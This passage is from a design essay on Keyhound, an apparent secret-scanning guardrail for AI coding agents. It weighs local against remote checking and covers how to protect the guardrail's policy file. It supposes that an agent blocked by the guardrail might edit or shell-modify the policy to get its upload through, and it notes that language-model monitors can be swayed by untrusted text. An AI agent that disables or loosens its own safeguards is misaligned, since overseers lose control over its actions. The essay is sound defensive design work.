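A local check keeps the data on the user's machine and works without a connection. A remote service can use a larger model, and its owner can improve it for everyone at once, but Keyhound would have to send the service the log, including the password. If the service keeps records of what it checks, those records accumulate its customers' secrets, like the agent traces that let an attacker into Cursor's systems.

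Removing the secrets before sending the data helps only partly, because the local program has to find them first. Sending hashes of possible passwords is safer than sending the passwords, but anyone with the hashes can still recover short or common passwords by hashing likely candidates. For Keyhound's task, a local check is clearly better.

A remote service is easier to justify for checks that require judgment, such as whether a command fits the user's request. Most agents already send their tool calls to a model provider, so a guardrail that uses the same provider doesn't expose the data to another company. However, a monitor built on a language model reads untrusted text, which can influence its decisions.

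Pinning the plugin doesn't stop a remote service from changing its behavior. Red Hat makes this point about tool servers, whose owners can change what the servers return without any commit or review. A remote service can also be slow or unavailable, so a guardrail that depends on one will have to fail open or closed more often than a local one.

### Protecting the policy

Keyhound's policy might allow test keys in a folder of examples. If the policy is an ordinary file in the project, the agent can edit it, perhaps while trying to fix an upload that Keyhound keeps blocking. A stranger who contributes to the project can edit it too. The plugin's files in the user's home directory are not much safer, because the agent's shell commands normally run with the same permissions as the plugin. Tang described the same problem for security products that run in user mode.

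The policy is safer if the agent runs in a sandbox that can't write to the policy's folder, or if the policy is kept under a different user account. Blocking only the agent's editing tool isn't enough, because a shell command could change the same file. A company can put the policy in managed settings. Projects could still supply their own rules, but only to add checks, as with the security-guidance plugin.

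The harness should also load the policy when a session starts and ask the user before it accepts a change to it. The prompt needs to show the change itself, because "Keyhound will no longer check the folder *deploy*" is easier to judge than a notice that a settings file has changed.

The user must still be able to change the policy or remove the plugin. Sophos suggested that only a security product itself should be able to lift its protection on Windows, with another way to remove the product if necessary. On a personal computer, Keyhound could require the user's system password to change the policy or remove the plugin, as long as the agent doesn't have that password and can't fill in the prompt.
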